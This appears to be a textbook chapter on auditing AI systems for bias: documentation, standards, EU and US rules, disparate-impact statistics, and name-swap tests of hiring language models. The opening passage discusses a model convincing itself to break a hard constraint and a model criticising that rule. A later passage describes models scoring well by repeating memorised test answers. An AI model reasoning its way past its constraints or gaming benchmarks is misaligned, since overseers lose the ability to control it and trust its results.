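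**Who chose the target, and which mistakes count as worse?** Anthropic trains its models to follow a "constitution", a document that sets out how it wants them to behave. One rule, which the card mentions, is that the model must obey certain hard constraints even when it views them as unethical. The model might obey a constraint when doing so is wrong, or it might convince itself to break one it should have kept. Anthropic has decided that the second mistake is worse. Many people would agree, but no test result could establish this, so it is an embedded value judgement that can be attributed to Anthropic. Anthropic also discloses that Sonnet 5 is the first of its models to criticise the rule, and an auditor would want to know how the company responded.

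The card has a section on crowd workers, whom Anthropic pays through outside platforms to help improve its models. According to the table of contents, this section and those on training data and usage policy all begin on page 8, and the next begins on page 9. The crowd worker section therefore takes up less than a page, which leaves little room for the instructions the workers followed. The card for Claude Opus 5, published a month later, also starts all three sections on a single page. The crowd worker section in the 2025 card for Claude 4 listed their tasks as choosing between answers, evaluating safety and trying to make the model misbehave. An auditor would have to request the rating guidelines to find out whether the workers had a reason to prefer confident prose.

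In a post on political even-handedness, Anthropic published the wording of several character traits that it trains into its models. One trait, for conversations that might involve biases, includes the belief that "my role is to inform, not to guide personal development". A teacher who heard a pupil express a prejudice might reasonably see guiding the pupil's development as part of their role. Anthropic says it regularly revises these traits, so an auditor has to find out which version applied to the model being tested.

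Documentation can show which groups of people a developer considered in its tests. In the summary of the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic reports clear gains in coding, searching, reasoning about images and professional tasks. These categories distinguish types of work rather than groups of users. An auditor would check the detailed results for breakdowns by language, dialect or nationality, and ask for any that were missing.

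The choice of what to count as progress is also a judgement. In its May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic gives as an example of good performance that the model acknowledges opposing views in political discussions much more often than its predecessor did. That is probably an improvement when the subject is abortion. If the subject is whether the climate is warming, it could make the answers less accurate. (Developers' tests for political bias come up again later.)

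### Bias profiles and management records

A published card is usually a summary written near the end of a project, but two international standards call for records that start earlier.

The first is IEEE 7003-2024, a standard on algorithmic bias from the engineers' association IEEE. Developers who follow it keep a *bias profile*, a running record of how they dealt with bias from the first design decisions until they retire the system. In it they identify the people who might influence the system or be affected by it, examine whether the data represent those people, assess risks, and list the uses they have validated the system for. They also keep checking whether the data or the world has changed since launch. If the insurer began using its screener to pick fraud investigators, the auditor could check whether the profile lists that use as validated.

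ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies to the organisation as a whole. An organisation that adopts it has to keep an AI policy, risk assessments, assessments of how its systems affect people and society, and the results of internal audits and management reviews. It also has to state which of the standard's 38 listed controls it applies and why it leaves out the others. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets the standard, but the certificate covers how it manages AI and doesn't guarantee any system's outputs. The insurer could be certified and still train its screener on ratings that are unfairly low for part-timers. The records would still help an auditor, because the risk assessment would probably show who signed it.

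### What the EU will require, and when

European Union law will require some of this documentation. The AI Act of 2024 classes some uses of AI, including recruitment, as high-risk, so it would cover the screener if the insurer operated in the EU. The current rules on data, set out in the European Commission's *Article 10*, apply to the provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. The provider's data management must cover design choices, the data's origin, labelling, possible biases and gaps, and its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The screener's provider would therefore have to defend using the managers' ratings as a measure of good work.

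The provider then has to compile a technical file. The list in the European Commission's *Annex IV* matches most of an auditor's questions:

- what the system optimises for, and the reasons and assumptions behind the main design choices;
- where the data came from, and how people selected, labelled and cleaned them;
- accuracy overall and for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used;
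- why the chosen performance measures are appropriate;
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed.

The signatures help an auditor trace a decision to a person. However, the list does not expressly require the provider to state how much worse it considers one kind of mistake than another. An auditor could argue that the cut-off is a "key design choice" and therefore needs a rationale, but a provider could record the number 60 without explaining it.

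In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties, mainly because the technical standards companies need to comply were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates, and the law firm Cooley lists them beside the old ones.

| Systems | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, such as large language models (lighter documentation duties) | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged, already in force |
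| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, education or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the system is exempt from the duties until the company significantly changes its design. Selling one unit before that date extends the exemption to later units of the same type. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. An auditor who examines a European hiring tool in 2028 may therefore find that its provider never had to write the file.

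Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The file goes to regulators and official assessors, but the public has no general right to read it. National bodies that enforce equality law can obtain it through the regulator if they need it for their work.

One change in the 2026 regulation makes bias easier to find. Developers often cannot test for differences between ethnic groups because data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data for this purpose in exceptional cases. The European Union has now extended this permission to companies that use those systems and to providers and users of other AI. Anyone relying on it must show that the processing is strictly necessary and that other data, including synthetic data, would not be adequate. They must also protect the data, not share them with other parties, and delete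 them after correcting the bias. The permission creates no duty to look for bias outside the high-risk category, but it makes a lack of data a weaker reason for leaving a group untested.

### The US memorandum on "unbiased AI"

The US government sets conditions on the large language models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, and in December the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, set out how agencies should apply it. Under the first of its two principles, *truth-seeking*, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, *ideological neutrality*, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan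 or ideological judgments" in outputs, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

The exception makes the second principle partly a disclosure rule, like the FTC's proposal. Read literally, it would allow a vendor to sell an agency a model with a stated point of view.

Agencies must ask every vendor for at least four things:

1. an acceptable use policy, which sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses;
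2. a model card, system card or data card;
3. resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
4. a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

Only the card is likely to record many design decisions. An agency that wants to know more may ask for system prompts, content filters, training details, and the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests. It may also ask what the vendor changed to comply with the rules of governments other than the US federal government, such as the EU or Colorado. All of this is optional, and a vendor can meet the minimum requirements without sharing any bias-test results.

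The memorandum has other limits. It sets no pass mark for either principle. It advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A reseller may know little about how the original developer built the model. National security systems are exempt, although the Office of Management and Budget encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. Models that an agency obtains under a free open-source licence are also exempt, but the Office encourages agencies to check them before use. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the Office extends it.

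Individual agencies can be stricter. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, includes a contract clause that requires contractors to run documented tests for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias. They must repeat the tests every year by default and supply summary results on request. The clause does not cover contracts to manage and operate the department's sites.

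The department also words its neutrality requirement differently from the White House. Its clause forbids a system to "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint by default, whatever the developer intended, so an auditor can look for a breach by testing outputs. The White House version requires showing that the developer intentionally encoded a judgement. For that, an auditor would probably need training instructions or internal messages, and the four minimum documents include neither.

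### How complete the documents are

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the latest edition of an annual study of what large AI developers disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, which cover the resources used to build a model, the model itself and its use. Several indicators concern value judgements directly, such as whether a company discloses the instructions it gives to the people who write training data, the objective of each training stage, and the behaviour it permits or prohibits. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. They let companies respond before finalising the scores.

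The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models, and what effects that use has.

The fall in the average score probably overstates how much more secretive companies became, though nobody can tell by how much. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team rewrote the indicators, made several of them stricter and scored a different set of companies. Some like-for-like disclosures did stop. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although a developer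 competing more closely to build the most capable model may have more to lose.

A high score also reflects the effort a company puts into reporting. Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own reports and engaged with the researchers. The index measures disclosure, so a company can earn the same point for candidly describing a poor labelling process as for describing a good one.

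Studies of smaller developers show a similar pattern. For *Systematic Analysis of 32,111 AI Model Cards Characterizes Documentation Practice in AI* (2024), Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most often and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. An auditor would particularly want the last two. The researchers also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor ones or none, and downloads of those models tended to rise afterwards. If that effect is real, developers have a commercial reason to write better cards.

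In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024), Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou analysed 7,433 dataset cards on the same site. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets with no downloads. The section on considerations for use, where developers can discuss bias and limitations, had the smallest share of the text. Both studies measured whether developers had written something but not whether it was true, which is much harder to measure.

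Some documentation is also moving out of public view. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct companies to share information privately. This may give regulators more information, but not journalists or academics.

### Checking the document against the system

Even complete documentation consists of claims by people who usually want the system to look good. The US health-records company Epic sold hospitals a model that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic's documentation reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in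 Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured an AUC of 0.63, and at the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. The difference doesn't prove that Epic invented its figures, because a model can work with one hospital's patients and one definition of sepsis and fail with others.

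To check a claim, an auditor needs to know the version of the system, the measure, the test data and the number of cases. Suppose a card for the résumé screener gives a false negative rate of 15% for applicants who took a career break. If the vendor tested only 20 good applicants and the screener missed 3, the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 38%. Suppose the auditor then finds 100 such applicants whose ability blind reviewers have confirmed, and the screener misses 27 of them. If the true rate were 15%, it should miss about 15, with a standard deviation of about 3.6 (the square root of 100 × 0.15 × 0.85). The auditor's result is more than three standard deviations above that, which is strong evidence against the card's figure.

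A language model's training data may also include the test questions, in which case the model can score well by repeating answers from that data. Developers can measure this overlap, but Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies disclosed it adequately. An auditor checking the gains reported in a system card should therefore prefer new questions to the published ones.

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues built a procedure for internal audits around documents. They call it SMACTR, after its stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. They designed it for use before launch, when a company can still change or abandon the system.

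For the screener, the auditors would first write down its purpose, the company's principles and the ways it could harm people (*scoping*). They would then identify and interview the people who built it and those with a stake in it (*mapping*). Next they would gather the datasheet, the model card and a checklist of the other documents the developers should have produced (*artifact collection*). They would then try to make the screener fail, and rank the failures by likelihood and severity (*testing*). Finally, they would compare the results with the company's principles, agree on repairs and compile the documents into a design history file, an idea Raji and colleagues took from medical device makers (*reflection*).

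Such a file lets the auditors work backwards from a bad result. Suppose testing shows that the screener misses twice as many good part-timers as good full-timers. According to the model card, the screener predicts managers' ratings. In the datasheet, the developers admit that managers had no written guidance on how to rate part-time staff. The interview notes show that the head of personnel approved the ratings, and the minutes show that a colleague had suggested re-marking claim files blind, but those at the meeting rejected this as too expensive. The auditors can now ask the company's managers to decide whether the saving justified losing good applicants.

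Raji and colleagues illustrated the procedure with an imaginary company, so their paper is not evidence of how often the procedure finds problems in practice. Internal auditors also answer to the company, so one who found the minutes about blind re-marking might leave them out of the report.

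## What records of past decisions show

The insurance company's software logs every score the résumé screener gives an applicant. After a year the log holds about 12,000 decisions, which an auditor can compare across groups without relying on what the developers wrote. The comparisons the auditor can make depend on what else the company recorded.

| What the auditor compares between groups | What the records must contain |
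|---|---|
| Selection rates | Each decision and each person's group |
| Outcomes of those accepted | Also how the accepted people turned out |
| Calibration | Also the scores, and outcomes for people at every level of score |
| Error rates | Also outcomes for everyone, including people the system rejected |

### The four-fifths rule and the significance test

The usual starting point in the United States is the four-fifths rule, the source of the 0.8 threshold for impact ratios. Federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies "generally" regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but a smaller gap may count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

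To find out whether a gap is statistically significant, auditors often calculate

z = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)],

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants, and *p̂* is the selection rate for both groups together. The bottom of the fraction is the typical gap that chance would produce if both groups had the same underlying chance of selection. By convention a gap is significant if z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time.

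The two tests can disagree in both directions:

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 48 of 80, or 60% | 5,000 of 10,000, or 50% |
| Women selected | 12 of 30, or 40% | 4,700 of 10,000, or 47% |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 (fails) | 0.94 (passes) |
| Typical gap from chance | 10.7 points | 0.7 points |
| z | 1.9 (not significant) | 4.2 (significant) |

The impact ratio measures how large a gap is, and z measures how hard the gap is to explain by luck. At the small employer the gap is large, but luck would produce one like it about 6% of the time. Selecting three more women would have brought the employer within the four-fifths rule, and selecting one fewer would have made the gap statistically significant. Luck does not plausibly explain the gap at the large employer, where 300 more women would have been selected at the men's rate. Whether that gap of three percentage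 points matters is a value judgement that more data won't settle. With a million applicants in each group, even a gap of 0.14 percentage points would be statistically significant.

The four-fifths rule is unreliable for small groups. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, written soon after the agencies issued it, showed that it can often lead to large errors, both finding an impact where none exists and missing a real one. If a screener gave each of 80 men and 30 women the same 50% chance of passing, one sex or the other would still fail the rule about 30% of the time. The result also depends on whether the auditor counts passes or rejections. If 98% of men and 90% of women pass, the impact ratio is 0.92, which passes the rule, yet the system rejects women five times as often as men.

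Raghavan and Kim (2026) argue in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule* that significance tests fix some of these defects but share others. They also point out that courts and developers use the tests for different purposes. A court uses them to judge whether a past practice has disadvantaged a group enough to deserve scrutiny. A developer who adopts the same test as a fairness measure builds the model to pass it, which makes a pass weaker evidence.

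The rule's official standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of federal employment law. The Justice Department says the opinion requires people who bring disparate-impact claims to show that a specific practice directly caused the unequal outcome, which would be hard without the employer's logs. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that the opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still lose such cases.

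The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) also plans to rescind the parts of the Guidelines that interpret the law. The National Law Review reports that the commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The commission has already eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). It also proposes to drop the duty to keep records of a selection procedure's impact, according to the American Society of Employers' *What's New at the EEOC*. This change may be more serious for auditors, because anyone can calculate an impact ratio whatever the Guidelines say, but only if the employer has kept the records.

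### Outcomes, calibration and errors

An auditor can't tell from a gap in selection rates alone whether a screener has misjudged anyone. The auditor also needs to know how people turned out, and companies often have outcomes only for those they accepted. If 90% of the part-timers a company hired did the job well, but only 80% of the full-timers did, the part-timers may have had to meet a higher standard to be hired.

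However, average success rates can mislead. A company might hire everyone with at least a 55% chance of success. Of 100 people it hires from group A, 50 have a 90% chance and 50 have a 55% chance, so about 72 succeed. Of 100 people from group B, only 10 have a 90% chance and the rest have a 55% chance, so about 58 succeed, even though the bar was the same for both groups. It is safer to compare people who barely cleared the bar, because they have a 55% chance in either group.

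To test calibration, the auditor sorts people into bands by score and compares the predicted and observed frequencies for each group in each band. If the fraud program gives 100 rural claims a score of about 0.3, roughly 30 should be fraudulent, with a standard deviation of 4.6. If only 18 are, the program is probably overstating the risk for rural customers. Good overall calibration can hide this, as can a small average error.

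Error rates can use the same z formula as selection rates, with different people in it. To compare false negative rates, the auditor counts only applicants who would in fact do the job well. Say the screener rejected 30 of 200 good full-timers (15%) and 18 of 60 good part-timers (30%). That gives a z of 2.6, so the difference is significant. The precision depends mostly on the 60 good part-timers, however many thousands of other applicants are in the log. (When groups have different base rates, a system that passes one of these tests will usually have to fail another.)

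### How a prediction of cost hid illness

The best-known use of such records is in health care. American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so commercial software picks out the patients who seem to need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

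Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. They had its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, along with the patients' insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. They also knew what the developers had trained the tool to predict. Outside researchers rarely get all of this information. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

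The researchers first compared the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the threshold for the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The tool did not use race as an input.

The researchers simulated a fairer selection by replacing the healthiest White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

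The cause was the training label, each patient's total medical costs in the following year, which the developers had used as a proxy for health need. The tool's cost predictions were close to calibrated for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because Black patients received less care for the same illness, accurate cost predictions understated how ill they were.

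The researchers then trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs they account for | Share of all active chronic conditions they account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
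| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three models predicted all three outcomes fairly well, so an ordinary accuracy check would have given little reason to prefer one. Yet the Black share nearly doubled from the top row to the bottom. Doctors' judgement did little to correct the tool. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random from the same score bands.

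The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. This replication makes the finding much stronger than a result from one hospital. The true gap may be wider, because patients who see doctors less often have fewer of their conditions diagnosed. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried a label that combined health with cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

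Whether this was a distortion or an embedded value judgement depends on the tool's goal. Obermeyer and colleagues treat health need as the stated goal, and the scores were distorted when measured against it. If a hospital had openly set out to find its most expensive patients, the same scores would have been accurate, and critics would have had to dispute the goal itself. The distortion need not have come from any intent to harm. The researchers grant that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, since the programmes are partly meant to save money and most of the industry did the same.

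### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger set of records from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants with online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from people picked at random from its database, and some models served more than one position. An employer's choice of those staff was a judgement about what a good worker looks like. The model recommended anyone who scored above 0.5, and the researchers think employers very probably rejected most of the applicants it did not recommend.

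Across all 1,746 positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold for adverse impact. But employers hire for individual positions, and combined figures can hide disparities within them. Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, counting adverse impact only when the ratio was below 0.8 and the result was statistically significant. Of the positions they could test, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to positions that showed adverse impact against them.

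Pooling hid these gaps because a model that favours a group for one job can offset a model that disfavours it for another. The researchers note that a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still have equal selection rates overall. Pooling can also create a gap that no individual job has. Suppose one job accepts 80% of applicants of either sex and another accepts 20%. If 80 of 100 men apply for the easier job and 80 of 100 women apply for the harder one, with the rest applying for the other job, 68 men and 32 women are accepted, and the impact ratio is 0.47.

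When auditors test hundreds of positions separately, some will fail by chance. Without correction, 136 of 772 positions failed for Black applicants. The researchers used a standard adjustment that limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures to 5%, which left about 82.

The vendor had tried to prevent this result. An earlier audit examined the data and source code of seven pymetrics models. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* reports that the audit found the modelling process met the legal bar, though the auditors published no bias figures for the finished models. The later study is consistent with that audit, because a model can pass on its developers' data and still fail on actual applicants. Raghavan and Kim's distinction between looking forward and looking back applies here.

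Since each applicant had one ID number, the researchers could also follow people from employer to employer, which a single employer's log would not allow. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which is more than independent decisions would produce. The researchers then had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models, and every applicant passed at least 52 of them.

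The games in the study may not resemble résumé screeners, and the newest records are four years old. Nobody measured how well the applicants would have done the job, so the study shows unequal selection but cannot show whether the models underrated Black applicants. Adverse impact can start a legal inquiry, but it does not by itself prove that an employer broke the law.

### When nobody recorded the group

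About 60% of the pymetrics applicants had no recorded race. Bommasani and colleagues used only self-reported data and expect that they undercounted the harm. They must have undercounted the number of people affected, but the true impact ratio for any one position could be higher or lower than the one they calculated if applicants who left the question blank differ from those who answered it.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), found the same problem in 116 published audits of hiring tools, which companies had commissioned to comply with a New York City law. Most of the audits reported no ratio that would fail the four-fifths rule. But many of the tools could have failed it, depending on which demographic groups the applicants with missing data belonged to.

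When a log doesn't record everyone's sex, an auditor can still calculate the limits of the possible disparity. For example, a log might show that 150 of 300 men and 135 of 300 women passed, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.9. It might also include 200 people of unknown sex, of whom 80 passed. If those 80 were all men and the 120 who failed were all women, the men's rate would be 230 of 380, the women's would be 135 of 420, and the ratio would drop to 0.53. If the 80 were women and the 120 were men, women would have done better than men. The true ratio is probably well inside those limits, but a report that gives only the 0.9 hides how uncertain that figure is.

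The alternative is to estimate each person's group. Lenders and health researchers in the United States often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a surname with an address:

probability of belonging to a group ∝ (share of people with that surname who are in the group) × (share of the group who live in that area).

Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are White and 40% are Black, and an applicant with that surname lives in an area that is home to 1 in 10,000 White Americans and 4 in 10,000 Black Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives a White-to-Black ratio of 0.6 to 1.6, so the probability that the applicant is Black is about 73%. This assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live.

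Random mistakes in these estimates make the gap between groups look smaller. If two groups of equal size have selection rates of 60% and 40%, and the auditor puts a random quarter of each in the wrong group, the measured rates are 55% and 45%. The impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.82, and a system that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass. Mistakes that aren't random can exaggerate a gap instead. The method tends to count Black people in mostly White areas as White. If they are richer than other Black people, those it still counts as Black will look worse off than Black people as a whole.

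### Outcomes that nobody observed

In the earlier cut-off table, the screener's false negative rate at a cut-off of 70 was 40%, because it missed 80 of 200 good applicants. The insurer could not work out that rate from its own records, because every false negative is someone it rejected. If it hired all 150 people who passed, it would know that 120 of them did well, but not that 80 of the 850 it rejected would have done well too.

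Training the next version of the screener on such records carries the same gap forward.

One remedy is to accept a few people at random from below the cut-off. If the insurer hired 50 of its 850 rejected applicants this way and 5 did well, it could estimate that it had missed about 85 good applicants, though the true number might be between about 30 and 185. A larger trial would narrow that range but lead to more bad hires, and a lender or a court may be unwilling to accept the extra mistakes. Researchers sometimes compare strict and lenient decision-makers who handle similar cases, since the lenient ones accept people whom the strict ones would reject. This works only if cases are assigned at random or nearly so.

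Obermeyer and colleagues mostly avoided the problem because the hospital recorded the health of all its patients, whatever their scores. They still had to check that the extra care had not changed the health measures. If it had, the patients with the highest scores would have looked healthier, and correct predictions would have looked wrong.

### Small groups within groups

A system can treat men and women equally, and Black and White applicants equally, while treating Black women badly. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply, and the system selects 60 Black men, 40 Black women, 40 White men and 60 White women. Both sexes and both races have a selection rate of 50%, but the impact ratio for Black women is 0.67.

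An auditor looking for such gaps soon has too few people to measure them precisely. With 400 applicants in one group and 40 in another, selection rates of 50% and 35% give a ratio of 0.7 but a z-score of only 1.8. Such a result is often reported as "no significant difference", which readers may take to mean no difference. A confidence interval would show that the data are consistent with a gap anywhere from almost zero to 30 percentage points.

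Auditors also often leave out small groups. Bommasani and colleagues, following EEOC guidance, tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. Gerchick and colleagues cite a review of 13 audit reports in which a fifth of the impact ratios had missing information, mostly for Indigenous groups. Combining several years of records helps if the system has not changed much over that period.

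### Controls that carry the bias

When a system shows a gap between groups, the company will often reply that the groups differ in some relevant way. The auditor can test this by comparing only people who are alike in that respect, or by using regression, which adjusts for several such *controls* at once. This is reasonable when the control is sound. For example, if a job involves driving, the auditor should compare only applicants who can drive.

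But suppose the insurer's control is a reference score from each applicant's last manager. The screener passes 70% of people with high scores and 10% of people with low ones, regardless of the hours they worked. Of 100 full-timers, 70 have high scores, so 52 pass. Of 100 part-timers, 40 have high scores, so 34 pass, and their impact ratio is 0.65. Controlling for the reference score makes the gap disappear. If those managers underrate part-timers, as the insurer's own managers did, controlling for their scores hides the bias the auditor was looking for.

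Obermeyer and colleagues see the same weakness in supervisors' ratings and in measured crime. In their study, an analyst who checked only whether Black and White patients with equal scores had equal costs would have found almost nothing wrong. Auditors should therefore report each gap with and without its controls, and explain why they trust each control.

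## Experiments that change one detail of the input

An auditor can't tell from the insurer's log why part-timers pass less often, because real applicants differ in many ways at once. An auditor who can run the screener can test this more directly by taking one application, changing a single detail, such as the applicant's name, and comparing the two outputs. Everything else in the file stays the same, so if the outputs differ consistently, the changed detail must be the cause. This is a matched-input test, which economists call a correspondence experiment.

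Someone still has to decide which details should make no difference. Most people would agree that a name shouldn't. An auditor can show that adding a career break lowers the score, but whether the screener should count the break depends on the job and on what the company values.

### From job adverts to language models

The method was first used to test people. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job adverts in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, some under names common among White Americans and others under names common among Black Americans. Résumés with White names got 50% more calls from employers, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. In 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters reported a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction after sending about 83,000 applications to 108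 of the largest US companies.

Auditors can give a language model the same résumé under two different names, thousands of times over, because the model normally keeps no memory from one request to the next. An employer would probably notice the duplicate. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used this method to test 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* They built 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job postings, identical within each pair except for the name, and asked each model whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview.

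### How to run the test

The auditor starts with base cases. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Real applications make the test realistic, but their contents can contradict the new name, so the researchers also had to remove details such as a mention of a husband or an ethnic background.

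Having software write the résumés is cheaper. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, use language models to write neutral résumés and then add signs of age, disability or other traits. They warn that a model adding such a sign may also change how qualified the applicant seems, which would spoil the comparison. They also include applicants who don't suit the job, because a biased system might wrongly advance some applicants as well as wrongly reject others.

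The auditor next chooses a cue to indicate what group the person belongs to. Names are the usual choice, but a name also suggests age and social class, so a careful auditor uses several for each group. The auditor should also check that the model infers the intended group from the cue. Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to state each applicant's race and gender, and the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.

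If one request includes several candidates, the auditor rotates their order, because being listed first may help a candidate. The auditor also has to choose whether to measure yes-or-no decisions or ratings. Decisions show who would lose an interview but not small changes in how favorably the model evaluates a candidate. Ratings show those changes, though some of them would never affect a decision.

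The comparison itself uses only the pairs in which the two versions got different answers. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the White name got an interview and *c* the number in which only the Black name did. If names made no difference, these pairs should split evenly, like coin tosses, and

z = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

should rarely be beyond 2 in either direction. For GPT-3.5, the oldest model that Gao and colleagues tested, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443. That gives a z of 13.7, so chance is not a plausible explanation, although the model gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of pairs. Several pairs often come from the same job posting or base résumé, and the analysis has to allow for that, because ten versions of one résumé tell an auditor less than ten different résumés.

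Large audits also involve many comparisons. An auditor who makes 36 independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold has an 84% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons. When Gao and colleagues applied it to their 14 models, two of the racial gaps that had looked significant no longer did.

An auditor who finds no disparity should show that the test could have detected one. One way is to plant a known disparity in the results and check that the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, planted disparities of four sizes in a set of rankings. They recovered a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but they could not reliably tell disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. This method tests only the analysis, not whether the model noticed the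 names.

### Results in every direction

Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose White names 2.1 percentage points more often than Black ones. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.9 points, while most of the newer models favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

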